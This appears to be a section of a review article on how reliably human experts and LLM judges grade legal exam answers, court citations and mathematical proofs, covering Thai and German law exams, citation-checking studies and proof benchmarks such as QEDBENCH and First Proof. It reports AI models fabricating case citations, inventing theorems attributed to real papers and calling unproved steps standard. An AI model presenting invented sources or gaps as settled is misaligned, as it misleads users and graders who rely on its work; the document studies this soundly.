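Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors agreed with each other enough to show a shared professional standard. Their main test compares the agreement on each pair of answers with a minimum implied by the share of professors who chose the model. But both numbers come from the same votes, so agreement can never fall below the minimum and the test can't fail. Comparing agreement with chance is a better test. Two professors who each independently choose Gemini 75.9% of the time would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.759² + 0.241²). The professors agreed well above that rate on policy questions (77%), which often have no right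 answer, but only slightly above it on doctrine questions (about 65%), which usually have one. The rate was about 65% for hypotheticals and 68% for cases and statutes.

The researchers found that Llama-4 Maverick agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did, so they used it to judge another 42,652 comparisons. This let them add newer models to the ranking, but a judge validated this way could also miss the same errors the professors missed.

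### One answer marked 1, 7 and 8

Exam marks are more informative than a forced choice, because examiners give reasons and apply a stated scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave a mock Thai bar exam to 42 people preparing for the real one and to eight language models. The examiners didn't know that any of the candidates were models. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each gave the same 15 answers a mark out of 10, using the same model answers and the official grading regulation.

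In one question, a company replaces its directors and registers the change. Before the official gazette publishes it, two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. According to the model answer, the seller can make the company pay. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code normally lets the company rely on the registered change, but Section 1023/1 makes an exception to protect a seller acting in good faith.

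The answer labeled C1 reached the right result on this part of the question and on a second part. It discussed good faith and cited Section 1023, but never cited Section 1023/1. The regulation sets the mark for a correct result by the quality of the reasoning, and the examiners chose opposite ends of the scale:

| Reasoning behind a correct result | Points | Marks for C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | Examiner A: 1 |
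| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | |
| Good | 7–8 | Examiner B: 7, Examiner C: 8 |
| Very good | 9–10 | |

All three examiners noticed the missing section, but the regulation doesn't say how much such an omission matters. Examiner A considered it decisive, in effect a cardinal error. The other two thought the discussion of good faith was enough, even though one of them, Examiner B, had written the model answer that relies on Section 1023/1.

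Both views are defensible. A student who explains the good-faith exception understands why the seller wins. But under the model answer's interpretation, Section 1023 alone favors the company, so a lawyer who cited only that section would give the court a reason to rule against the seller.

The three marks average 5.3, which corresponds to "acceptable" reasoning, a description no examiner chose. Because candidates need about half marks to pass, the average also turns one clear fail and two clear passes into a bare pass. Another answer in the same set received 6, 6 and 5, which average 5.7. Someone who saw only the averages would think the examiners had judged the two answers almost identically. The median would give C1 a 7 and hide Examiner A's objection completely.

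Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave C1 5.5, 6 and 5.5 points. These scores are very close to the average, but none of them matches any examiner's view. All three models did identify the problem, since each mentioned Section 1023/1 in its explanation.

Two other answers left out the same section, and the examiners split the same way, giving 1, 7 and 7 points to one and 2, 6 and 6.5 to the other. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 averaged at least 5 points on the three answers. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A's average of 1.3, but it gave C1 5.5 points. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that if developers choose the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts, they will tend to reject any judge that grades like the minority.

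Harsh marking alone doesn't explain Examiner A's disagreement with the other two examiners. On the other 12 answers, A's average was 5.5, not far below the others' 6.3 and 6.1, and A gave two of those answers a higher mark than either colleague did. The three disputed answers account for most of the panel's low agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that works for numerical marks and several graders, was 0.36 over all 15 answers and 0.73 without those three.

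Three answers to one question are too few to show how often such disagreements occur. In this case, one sentence in the regulation about missing citations could probably have resolved the dispute. Averaging in more examiners' grades would only have hidden it.

### How far apart legal marks usually are

A gap of seven points out of ten is extreme, but large differences are common. Nagl describes a German mock exam for beginners in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

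This figure compares the two most extreme marks, so it grows with the number of markers. If the marks for each script roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen markers would differ by about two points on average. That difference is still substantial, and it fits the reliability of .58 for one American law professor in the 1968 study. In a recent German benchmark, BenGER, three reviewers who couldn't see each other's marks reached a similar .63.

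A point scheme can bring marks closer together. Nagl cites a study by Strecker and colleagues in which the spread was 2.94 points for a group with a grading scheme and 5.25 for a group without one.

These figures make a single professor's marks a weak standard for validating an LLM judge. Cope and colleagues compared GPT-5's marks on US law-school finals with professors' marks. Nagl reports that when they reviewed the largest differences, they found mistakes by professors as well as by the model. Large disagreements are therefore a good place to look for errors, as long as the reviewer doesn't assume the human is right.

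### Defensible alternatives and follow-on errors

A legal answer that departs from the model solution may still be right. Under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. A weakly argued solution can, however, earn fewer points than a well-argued one.

The law also forbids counting the same error twice. If a later step is wrong only because of an earlier decision, the examiner may decide how much weight this follow-on error carries but can't penalize it as a new mistake.

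Nagl found no study that tested whether an automatic grader handles either situation correctly. Both are hard to grade with a rubric written for a single route to the answer.

Suppose an exam asks what a seller owes a buyer for failing to deliver a bicycle. Step A, worth 4 points, is whether they made a contract and at what price. Step B, worth 6, is the amount of damages. The model solution finds a contract at €400. A replacement costs €600, so the damages are €200. Three candidates depart from this solution:

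| Candidate's answer | Fair treatment | Rubric that accepts only €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensibly argues that there was no contract, and stops | Credit for step A, while step B does not arise | No points for step B |
| Wrongly sets the price at €500 and correctly calculates damages of €100 from it | Deduction for the wrong price only | No points for step B |
| Wrongly sets the price at €500, then forgets to subtract it and awards €600 | Deductions for both mistakes | No points for step B |

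The rubric is too harsh on the first two candidates. It also gives the second and third the same score, even though the third made a new mistake that the second did not. A judge has to follow each candidate's own reasoning to tell those two apart.

Simply telling the judge to skip steps that don't arise would not fix the first case. Nagl shows why with the same points, 4 for step A and 6 for step B. If both steps count toward the total, a candidate who defensibly stops after step A can get at most 40%. If the judge removes step B from the total, the same work can earn 100%, although the candidate has done much less than someone who completed both steps. The examiner has to decide what would count as an equally good performance on the shorter route.

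BenGER provides some indirect evidence that LLM judges struggle with defensible alternatives. Its judge compares each answer with a reference solution, and presentation and results reached by a different route were among the areas where it disagreed most with human graders. That doesn't show how many of those answers were defensible. Nagl proposes testing judges on altered answers. For a follow-on error, a researcher would change an early decision, keep the later steps consistent with it, and check that the score changes only as much as the examiner's rule allows. Such a test should also include indefensible alternatives, because a judge that accepts other routes too readily would miss real errors.

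Lawyers can agree closely on grades even if their rubric treats alternatives unfairly. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) built rubrics from Korean court judgments. Each rubric lists the issues in a case and the court's conclusion on each. Two groups of lawyers used the rubrics to grade 44 model-written predictions of how a court had ruled. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.87, far above the Thai examiners' 0.36.

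The lawyers had much less room to disagree because they only had to decide whether an answer mentioned an issue and reached the same conclusion as the court. An answer that argued the other side of an issue well would get no credit for correctness on that issue. This rubric makes sense when the task is to predict a judgment, but it would be unfair in an exam that rewards good arguments on either side.

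The LLM judges in this study were more lenient than the lawyers. GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to treat similar but distinct legal concepts as the same, so it gave credit for issues that an answer had not addressed. LLM judges can therefore be too lenient about legal concepts, as well as too strict about alternative routes.

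Nagl recommends validating a judge against a set of acceptable marks, instead of a single one, when several marks are defensible. The set for C1 could include 1 and 7, with each examiner's reason attached. Nagl cites work by Guerdan and colleagues, in which judges chosen for their agreement with forced single labels performed up to 31% worse.

### Citations that look right until someone opens them

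Examiner A objected to a citation missing from the answer. A bad citation can be harder to notice than a missing one, because it makes the argument look well supported. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 US court filings with fabricated citations.

In one filing, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that doesn't exist. In another, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a point it doesn't address, that someone suing for defamation must show exactly what the statement was and where it came from. A database search exposes the first error, but someone has to read the decision to find the second, because the case name, volume and page number are all genuine.

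Other errors fall between these two. The volume and page number may belong to a different case from the one named, a quotation may be slightly wrong, or the cited page may not contain the relevant passage.

Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 case citations. Nonexistent or mismatched cases made up around 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a document with ten citations would contain at least one bad citation about half the time, if the errors were independent. The true rate of misleading citations is higher, because this count leaves out real cases that don't support the claim.

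The same study measured how well language models catch such errors. The researchers compiled 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs in which they had planted errors. The excerpts contained 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were faulty. GPT-5, with legal search tools, found 84.4% of the faulty citations. It caught 83.2% of citations to cases that don't support the claim, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because the free databases often lack page information. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tests whether the cited page of a real source supports a claim, also reports that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

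GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only about 41% of its flags were correct, a figure calculated from its catch rate of 84.4% and its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. A few of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors, because lawyers make citation mistakes too. The system found several such mistakes in a separate set of briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use.

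Legal research tools with access to real sources still hallucinate. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The benchmark tests 13 models that can search the web and a database of court decisions. Practicing attorneys wrote its 413 questions and rubrics, and an LLM judge applies the rubrics.

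An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations pass a source check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points, but only 42.9% of its answers were fully correct. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. Partial credit can make such an answer look nearly right, but it fails under the all-or-nothing rule, however many points it earns elsewhere.

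The source check catches errors that the rubric doesn't. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every rubric criterion but included a citation link that was invalid or led to something other than the claimed source. On average, 27.2% of answers passed both tests, so about one in seven answers with a perfect rubric score failed the source check. Some of these failures may be harmless, such as a mistyped link to a real case. The source check can also miss errors. A working link to *Blackwell v. Eskin* would pass even if the decision didn't support the claim, and the error would lower the score only if a rubric criterion covered that point.

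## Graders of contest and university-level proofs

Graders of contest proofs can miss errors even though they can usually check a proof from the page alone and often have an official solution to compare it with. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that when two trained judges disagreed about a model-written proof, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error. Lawyers, by contrast, have to open the cited case to find a misleading citation, and referees of research proofs don't have an official solution.

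### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

The corpus, first published in June 2025, contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level, and the rest come from undergraduate competitions. Six models wrote the proofs: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek R1. The 13 judges had either competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it. Over four weeks, they marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. About 43% of the proofs passed.

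Judges were instructed to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 of the usual 7 competition points, so a proof could pass with a small calculation slip or an easily proved missing case. They had to fail a proof that called a difficult step trivial, left out long stretches of algebra, generalized from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem they couldn't quickly find online. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 olympiad geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often for problems unrelated to geometry, at points where it seemed to be stuck.

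Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If the pass rate for these proofs was also 43%, kappa is about 0.80, far above the roughly 0.36 for HealthBench's physicians. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Some came from unclear instructions, which the team rewrote. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not prevent.

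Such an error can be as small as a reversed inequality, as one of DeepSeek R1's mistakes shows. R1 had a lower bound of 3 − S/3, where S is a sum of three cube roots, and correctly showed that S is at least 3. A larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so the bound is at most 2, but R1 wrote that it was at least 2. A reader who follows the method without checking the direction of the inequality will accept the step.

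The models' solutions seldom included warnings to the judges about such weaknesses. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, also found that when two teaching assistants gave a student's proof different marks for quality, it was often because one had missed an error. Three graduate and three undergraduate assistants in a US undergraduate course shared 30 answers to a five-part question, with one graduate and one undergraduate marking each answer. The two gave the same mark for quality 87% of the time.

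From the 90.4% agreement, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that judges err independently and are as likely to reject a good proof as to accept a bad one. But if most disputes come from overlooked errors, it makes more sense to assume that judges miss errors and rarely invent them. The same figures then imply that each judge passes about 8% of flawed proofs, and that about 12% of the proofs a single judge passes are flawed. These estimates are rough, and would be too low if judges tend to miss the same errors.

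### Machine-written lists of possible issues

The judges couldn't spend hours on every proof. After they had graded several hundred, the team began showing them a short summary by o4-mini with each proof. Each summary described the argument and listed up to four possible issues and their locations, with the most serious first. The team instructed o4-mini to flag anything doubtful but not to give a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them much faster and better at detecting errors.

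Judges who see a model's summaries may adopt its assessment instead of forming their own. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini judge the proofs separately and compared how often it agreed with the human judges before and after they began receiving the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not introduced bias. They also left the summaries out of experiments in which o4-mini selected the best of several proofs, because its assessments could have influenced both the selection and the human verdict on the selected proof.

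The comparison would probably have exposed judges who copied o4-mini, but it can't rule out subtler effects. Judges might have caught more of the errors o4-mini listed and fewer of those it missed, with no change in overall agreement. The result is also slightly at odds with the judges' own reports. If o4-mini had pointed out many real errors that they would otherwise have missed, their verdicts would probably have moved closer to its own. A stronger test would give the same proofs, containing known errors, to judges with and without the summaries.

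The summaries may also have been weakest for o4-mini's own proofs, which make up almost a third of the corpus. When o4-mini judged proofs by four models, it was least accurate on its own proofs, at 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were also worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models.

### A false claim in the expected structure

LLM judges vary widely in how well they grade proofs. In a later revision of the corpus study, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, and a majority vote over five runs raised this to 90.8%. GPT-4.1, the standard judge for HealthBench, matched it on 61.4%. Since 64% of the proofs were incorrect, a judge that rejected every proof would have done better than GPT-4.1.

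A correct-or-incorrect verdict doesn't show how serious a judge thinks an error is. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues compared LLM judges with experts on a scale from 0 to 7 in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (October 2025). Five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a hard North American undergraduate contest, scored 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Gemini wrote a marking scheme for each of the 145 problems, which the experts used as a guide but could depart from. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

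The best judge in the study, ProofGrader, is o3 given a reference solution and the marking scheme. It grades each proof five times and takes the median. Its score was within one point of the expert score on 77.7% of proofs, more than one point too high on 10.8%, and more than one point too low on 12.2%.

One of the generous scores went to o3's own solution to problem 2 of the 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. The solution had the sections, lemmas and final condition that a grader would expect from the marking scheme, and several of its manipulations were correct. But o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and so falsely claimed that a whole range of pairs (a, b) always satisfied the constraint. The central argument depended on this claim.

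A simpler, invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the problem is to find all positive numbers a and b for which ab > a + b. A solution correctly rearranges this to (a − 1)(b − 1) > 1, then states that it holds whenever both numbers are greater than 1. That is false when both are 1.5, because the product is 2.25 and the sum is 3. The solution still contains a rearrangement, a condition on a and b, and a final range, in the order a marking scheme would list them. A judge that only looks for these parts will award most of the points, though it could find the error by testing the pair (1.5, 1.5).

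In another case, ProofGrader misclassified the error. R1's whole method depended on the claim that a certain function was never negative, which simple counterexamples disprove. ProofGrader tends to treat such a claim as unjustified, for which it deducts few points. That would be fair if the claim were true, but this one could not be justified because it was false.

o3 graded much more leniently without the marking scheme and reference solution. It gave one solution to a Putnam problem 7 points and called it essentially correct. With both documents, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the same solution 1 point. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs whose scores differed most between the two setups, and 80% of them had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental error.

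Part of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts may come from using the same marking schemes. When o3 used newly generated schemes instead, its average distance from the expert scores rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment before settling on a score, which may have moved their scores closer to an LLM judge's.

### How partial credit outweighs a fatal gap

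One of the marking schemes in the study is for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial must have a root that is not a real number. The scheme awards points for four steps:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show that two factors of the polynomial lack the same power of x | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
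| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

Only the last step connects the coefficients to the roots. A proof that gets it wrong has not shown that a nonreal root exists, but it can still earn up to 5 of 7 points because the scheme gives credit for the first three steps. That score is a sensible reward for a student who did most of the work, but a misleading measure of whether the proof is valid.

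Converting such scores into verdicts can cause flawed proofs to be marked correct. The Open Proof Corpus required its judges to accept proofs worth 5 points or more, and illustrated this threshold with examples of small slips. Those judges would probably have rejected a proof with a broken final step, but a program that applied the same threshold to this scheme's scores would mark it correct.

Marking schemes can prevent this with a lower cap. The same scheme gives at most 3 points to a proof that stops after the second step, however well it is written. Limiting a proof with a flawed last step to 4 points would keep it below the cut-off and still reward the earlier work.

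### Flaws that LLM judges noticed and excused

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026), 48 experts with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs of 272 problems in university mathematics. The proofs came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

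The scale has six values. A complete proof gets 1, and one with a single oversight, such as a small missing case, gets 0.9. A proof with an isolated minor error gets 0.75, and one with an error that affects other parts of the proof gets 0.5. Severe failures get 0.25 or 0. A proof needs at least 0.9 to pass.

Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them, and the table compares three of the judges with the experts. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other percentages.

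| Judge | Passed, of all proofs | Passed, of those experts failed | Failed, of those experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its many mistakes in both directions partly canceled out. GPT-5.2 Pro was the better judge, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. These rates are for judges from early 2026, and stronger models have since come out.

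The judges in the main experiment gave a score first and explained it afterwards, so the rates don't separate flaws they missed from flaws they excused. Gonzalez and colleagues also inspected runs in which the judges wrote a critique, and found that the judges often described a substantial flaw but still passed the proof or scored it too generously. These were outweighed errors, so better error detection alone would not have changed the result.

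A graph theory problem from the benchmark helps explain how a judge can excuse a serious flaw. It concerns the dual of a graph drawn without crossings, which has a point in each region of the drawing and connects two points across every edge that separates their regions. The proof needs a one-to-one match between the points of the original graph and the regions of the dual, which exists only if the original graph is connected. Several models assumed the match without addressing whether the graph was connected.

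Two separate triangles show why connectedness matters. They have 6 points and 6 edges, and divide the plane into 3 regions (the inside of each triangle and the outside), so the dual has 3 points and 6 edges. The dual is connected, so by Euler's formula it has edges − points + 2 = 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 regions. The 6 points of the original drawing therefore can't be matched one to one with the regions of the dual.

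A grader who notices the unstated assumption still has to decide how much it matters. A grader who treats it as a small missing case will give the proof 0.9, which is a pass. But if the assumption is what the problem asks the solver to prove, the proof is circular and deserves 0.5 or less. The experts routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a model skipped a core derivation or assumed without saying so that a graph was finite. LLM judges often gave credit for a persuasive structure instead.

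Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation (correlations of 0.16 and 0.17). Notation density accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their scores, and it had no clear effect on GPT-5.2 Pro's scores.

LLM judges can also deduct too much for the errors they notice. In the course with the teaching assistants, a grading system built on o3-mini often identified students' mistakes correctly but took off more marks than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip and for using a different approach from the instructor's. On the last part of the question, its marks for solution quality matched those of either group of assistants only 33% of the time, while the assistants matched each other 93% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that such systems point out possible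 problems and leave the final mark to a person.

### Agreement on the type of error

The score depends on the kind of mistake a grader sees, so it matters whether experts classify mistakes in the same way. In *GTBench*, a graph theory benchmark (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, June 2026), three experienced university graders marked answers to 11 graduate-level proof problems. The answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For each faulty proof, the graders chose one of four error types: an invented or misstated theorem, a suitable method with a mistake in its execution, an unsuitable method, or an argument that stops too early.

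In most cases, at least two of the three graders chose the same error type. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because if three people picked among four types at random, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time. The figure would be higher if they all favored the most common type, which was a mistake in execution. Nader and colleagues calculated kappa only for whether a proof was correct. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, depending on the pair of graders and the prompt given to the models.

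The type of error can affect both the score and the remedy. An argument that stops too early may need only one more case, but one that relies on a false theorem may be beyond repair. On a problem about even cycles, two of the experts found that models had invented or misstated a theorem. GPT-4o, the LLM judge in this benchmark, classified the errors as unsuitable methods. Both descriptions lead to a fail, but only the experts' description identifies the statement to look up.

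GPT-4o was sometimes more lenient than the experts and sometimes stricter. It accepted 27% of Mistral's proofs under the basic prompt, while the experts accepted 12% on average. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it accepted none of Gemini's proofs, while the experts accepted 18%. Those answers averaged 7,611 words, and the human graders also had trouble finding the main argument in them. With 11 problems, each proof accounts for 9 percentage points, so these gaps reflect only a few proofs.

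### Pass or fail, or points

A pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish a flawless proof from one with a repairable slip, because both pass. It also gives no credit for good partial work, so a proof that lacks one difficult case fails just like a page of nonsense. This matters most when someone has to choose between several imperfect proofs.

Ma and colleagues had graders choose the best of 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems. Choosing the best proof every time would have given an average expert score of 4.62 out of 7. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, while those of a simple pass-or-fail judge averaged 2.48. But ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs per proof, so its finer scale may not explain the whole difference. In a similar test, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose between its own proofs without a marking scheme. Scoring from 0 to 7 worked about as well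 as pass-or-fail grading, and both did worse than comparing proofs in pairs.

Point-based grading can also be unfair to good work. In one case, R1 began with a wrong approach, started again and reached a valid proof. Experts grade the final argument, but ProofGrader tends to count the abandoned attempt against such a proof, and it gave this one almost no points. In another case, R1 lost the points for several steps because of a single flaw and also received a general deduction for it, although most of its case analysis was right. German law examiners must not count an error twice in this way.

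When Gonzalez and colleagues asked the LLM judges for a plain pass or fail, the lenient ones still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. But pass-or-fail grading does prevent points for sound steps from hiding a broken one in an average. In analysis, many proofs scored 0.75 because they were well organized but contained a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. A model that writes four such proofs gets the same average as one that writes three complete proofs and leaves the fourth page blank, although the first model has proved nothing. Benchmark authors could record both whether each proof is valid and a score for progress, and use the score only to rank proofs with the same verdict.

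## Referees of research-level proofs in the First Proof tests

Unlike a contest proof, a research proof may be the first of its kind, so a referee has to work out whether an unfamiliar argument is correct and whether the papers it cites contain the results it relies on. The First Proof project tested AI systems on research-level problems three times in 2026. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not yet published, and from the second round on, specialists refereed the AI solutions much as they would for a journal.

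### An informal first round

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, which posed ten questions from their own research. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week, during which anyone could publish a solution. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, but nobody graded them formally. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

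OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Less than a week later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI listed five proofs as probably correct and said it was no longer confident in a sixth, for problem 2. OpenAI credits the official First Proof commentary and "further community analysis", but does not say what the error was or who found it.

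Paul Nelson, who contributed problem 2, wrote the official commentary on it. He examined a proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in the organizers' own trials, not OpenAI's submission, so it is unclear whether the two share a mistake. The ChatGPT proof reduces the problem to finding a function V for which a certain integral is not zero. ChatGPT tried to rule out cancellation by choosing V so that the integrand is constant wherever it is nonzero. It relied on a "standard" existence result about where V is nonzero, but Nelson points out that no V can satisfy the condition in that result.

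Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to have solved six problems, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that not all experts accepted one of the proofs.

### Four verdicts and the line between them

In *First Proof Second Batch* (June 2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the open discussion with formal refereeing. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were university-built harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and use them to check and improve the answers. A technical fault left one harness without a solution to one problem, so there were 39 solutions in total.

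Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. An editorial board then turned their recommendations into one of four verdicts:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining objections concern style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
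- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Only the first two verdicts counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When some referees asked where that line was, the organizers told them to imagine a mathematician in the field correcting the flaw. The flaw was minor if the referee would be confident enough in the result not to review the correction.

A referee thought the approach in one solution to problem 10 was correct but estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix it, so it needed major revisions.

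Referees in the First Proof tests consider only how hard a flaw is to repair, and good work elsewhere in the proof doesn't make the repair easier. This avoids a weakness of partial credit for contest proofs, where points for sound steps can outweigh a broken one.

The table shows the editors' verdicts. First Proof labels each solution with the problem number and the system's letter, so 4C is ChatGPT's solution to problem 4.

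| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B: Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D: Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who also worked on the UCLA system, warns against reading seven out of ten as a 70% score, because no single system solved all seven. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted some of its runs.

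### Detail in the easy steps, citations at the hard one

Many of the rejected solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest step, either by calling it standard or by citing a paper that did not contain the result.

The referees found the writing in Solution 8C generally lucid. The solution spends a long time on easy material but gives only one vague paragraph to the crucial step. That paragraph claims that the result follows from standard arguments and cites several important works in the field. The standard arguments are not sufficient, and the cited works are not relevant to the claim.

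Problem 4 asks for a proof of a bound on certain maps between four-dimensional boxes. In 4C, ChatGPT invented a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially the statement to be proved, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such statement.

The error in 5C is much harder to see. Problem 5 is to determine whether a randomly fluctuating curve can have more than one invariant measure, a statistical state that stays the same over time. ChatGPT correctly answered that it can have at most one. But its proof cites a theorem as if it held from every starting point, when it holds only from almost every starting point.

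An analogy shows why this error is fatal. Suppose a particle wanders forever inside whichever of two closed rooms it starts in. Each room has its own long-run state, so there are two invariant measures. "Almost every" starting point means all of them except a set to which a chosen measure gives no weight. If we choose the first room's state as the measure, we can ignore the whole second room. It is then true that from almost every starting point, the particle only goes where the first state has weight, whether or not there is a second room. If the same claim held from every starting point, there could be no second room. ChatGPT cited this stronger version, so it assumed the hard part of the problem instead of proving it.

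Two solutions to problem 3 also depended on results that the cited sources do not contain. The problem concerns a weighted sum of independent yes-or-no events, each with probability p, where the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p. For 3B, the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the two supposedly known lemmas. For 3C, they noted that even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which a specialist would know is still open and can't be settled by a routine citation.

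A citation can also lend support to a false definition. The referees found that 10D contained a made-up definition of the property it was meant to prove and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property in the required generality.

### How specialists found the errors

The first round's commentaries explain how experts find such errors. Several contributors knew that a proof had to be wrong before they found the faulty line.

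Mohammed Abouzaid's question in that round was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. An AI proof moved the area around each corner and edge into a standard position, without any discussion of whether these choices were compatible. Abouzaid concluded that there must be a gap. After a careful reading, he found it in the claim that the areas around the edges and corners can be chosen not to overlap. They must overlap, because every edge ends at a corner.

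Shmuel Weinberger rejected a whole family of proofs for the same reason. They tried to rule out a certain kind of object using only two of its general properties, but a published construction has both, so no argument from those properties alone can work. Weinberger also disproved one of the theorems used in these proofs with a simple counterexample, in which every point on a line shifts by the same distance.

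In the second round, a referee tested two inequalities in four dimensions by scaling all the boxes by a factor of c. The left sides were multiplied by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

These checks rely on knowing what the method can and can't prove, and a general mathematician reading line by line might not know that. The problem authors had suggested the referees for their expertise in the relevant field. The editors say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error in 5C, although the disputed claim is labeled the "key point" in the solution.

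In their reports, the referees also compared the AI solutions with the problem authors' own, which another expert had already checked. Journal referees usually lack such a reference. Solutions 1D and 8D were attempts to prove the opposite of the true answer, and anyone who knew the answer could see this immediately.

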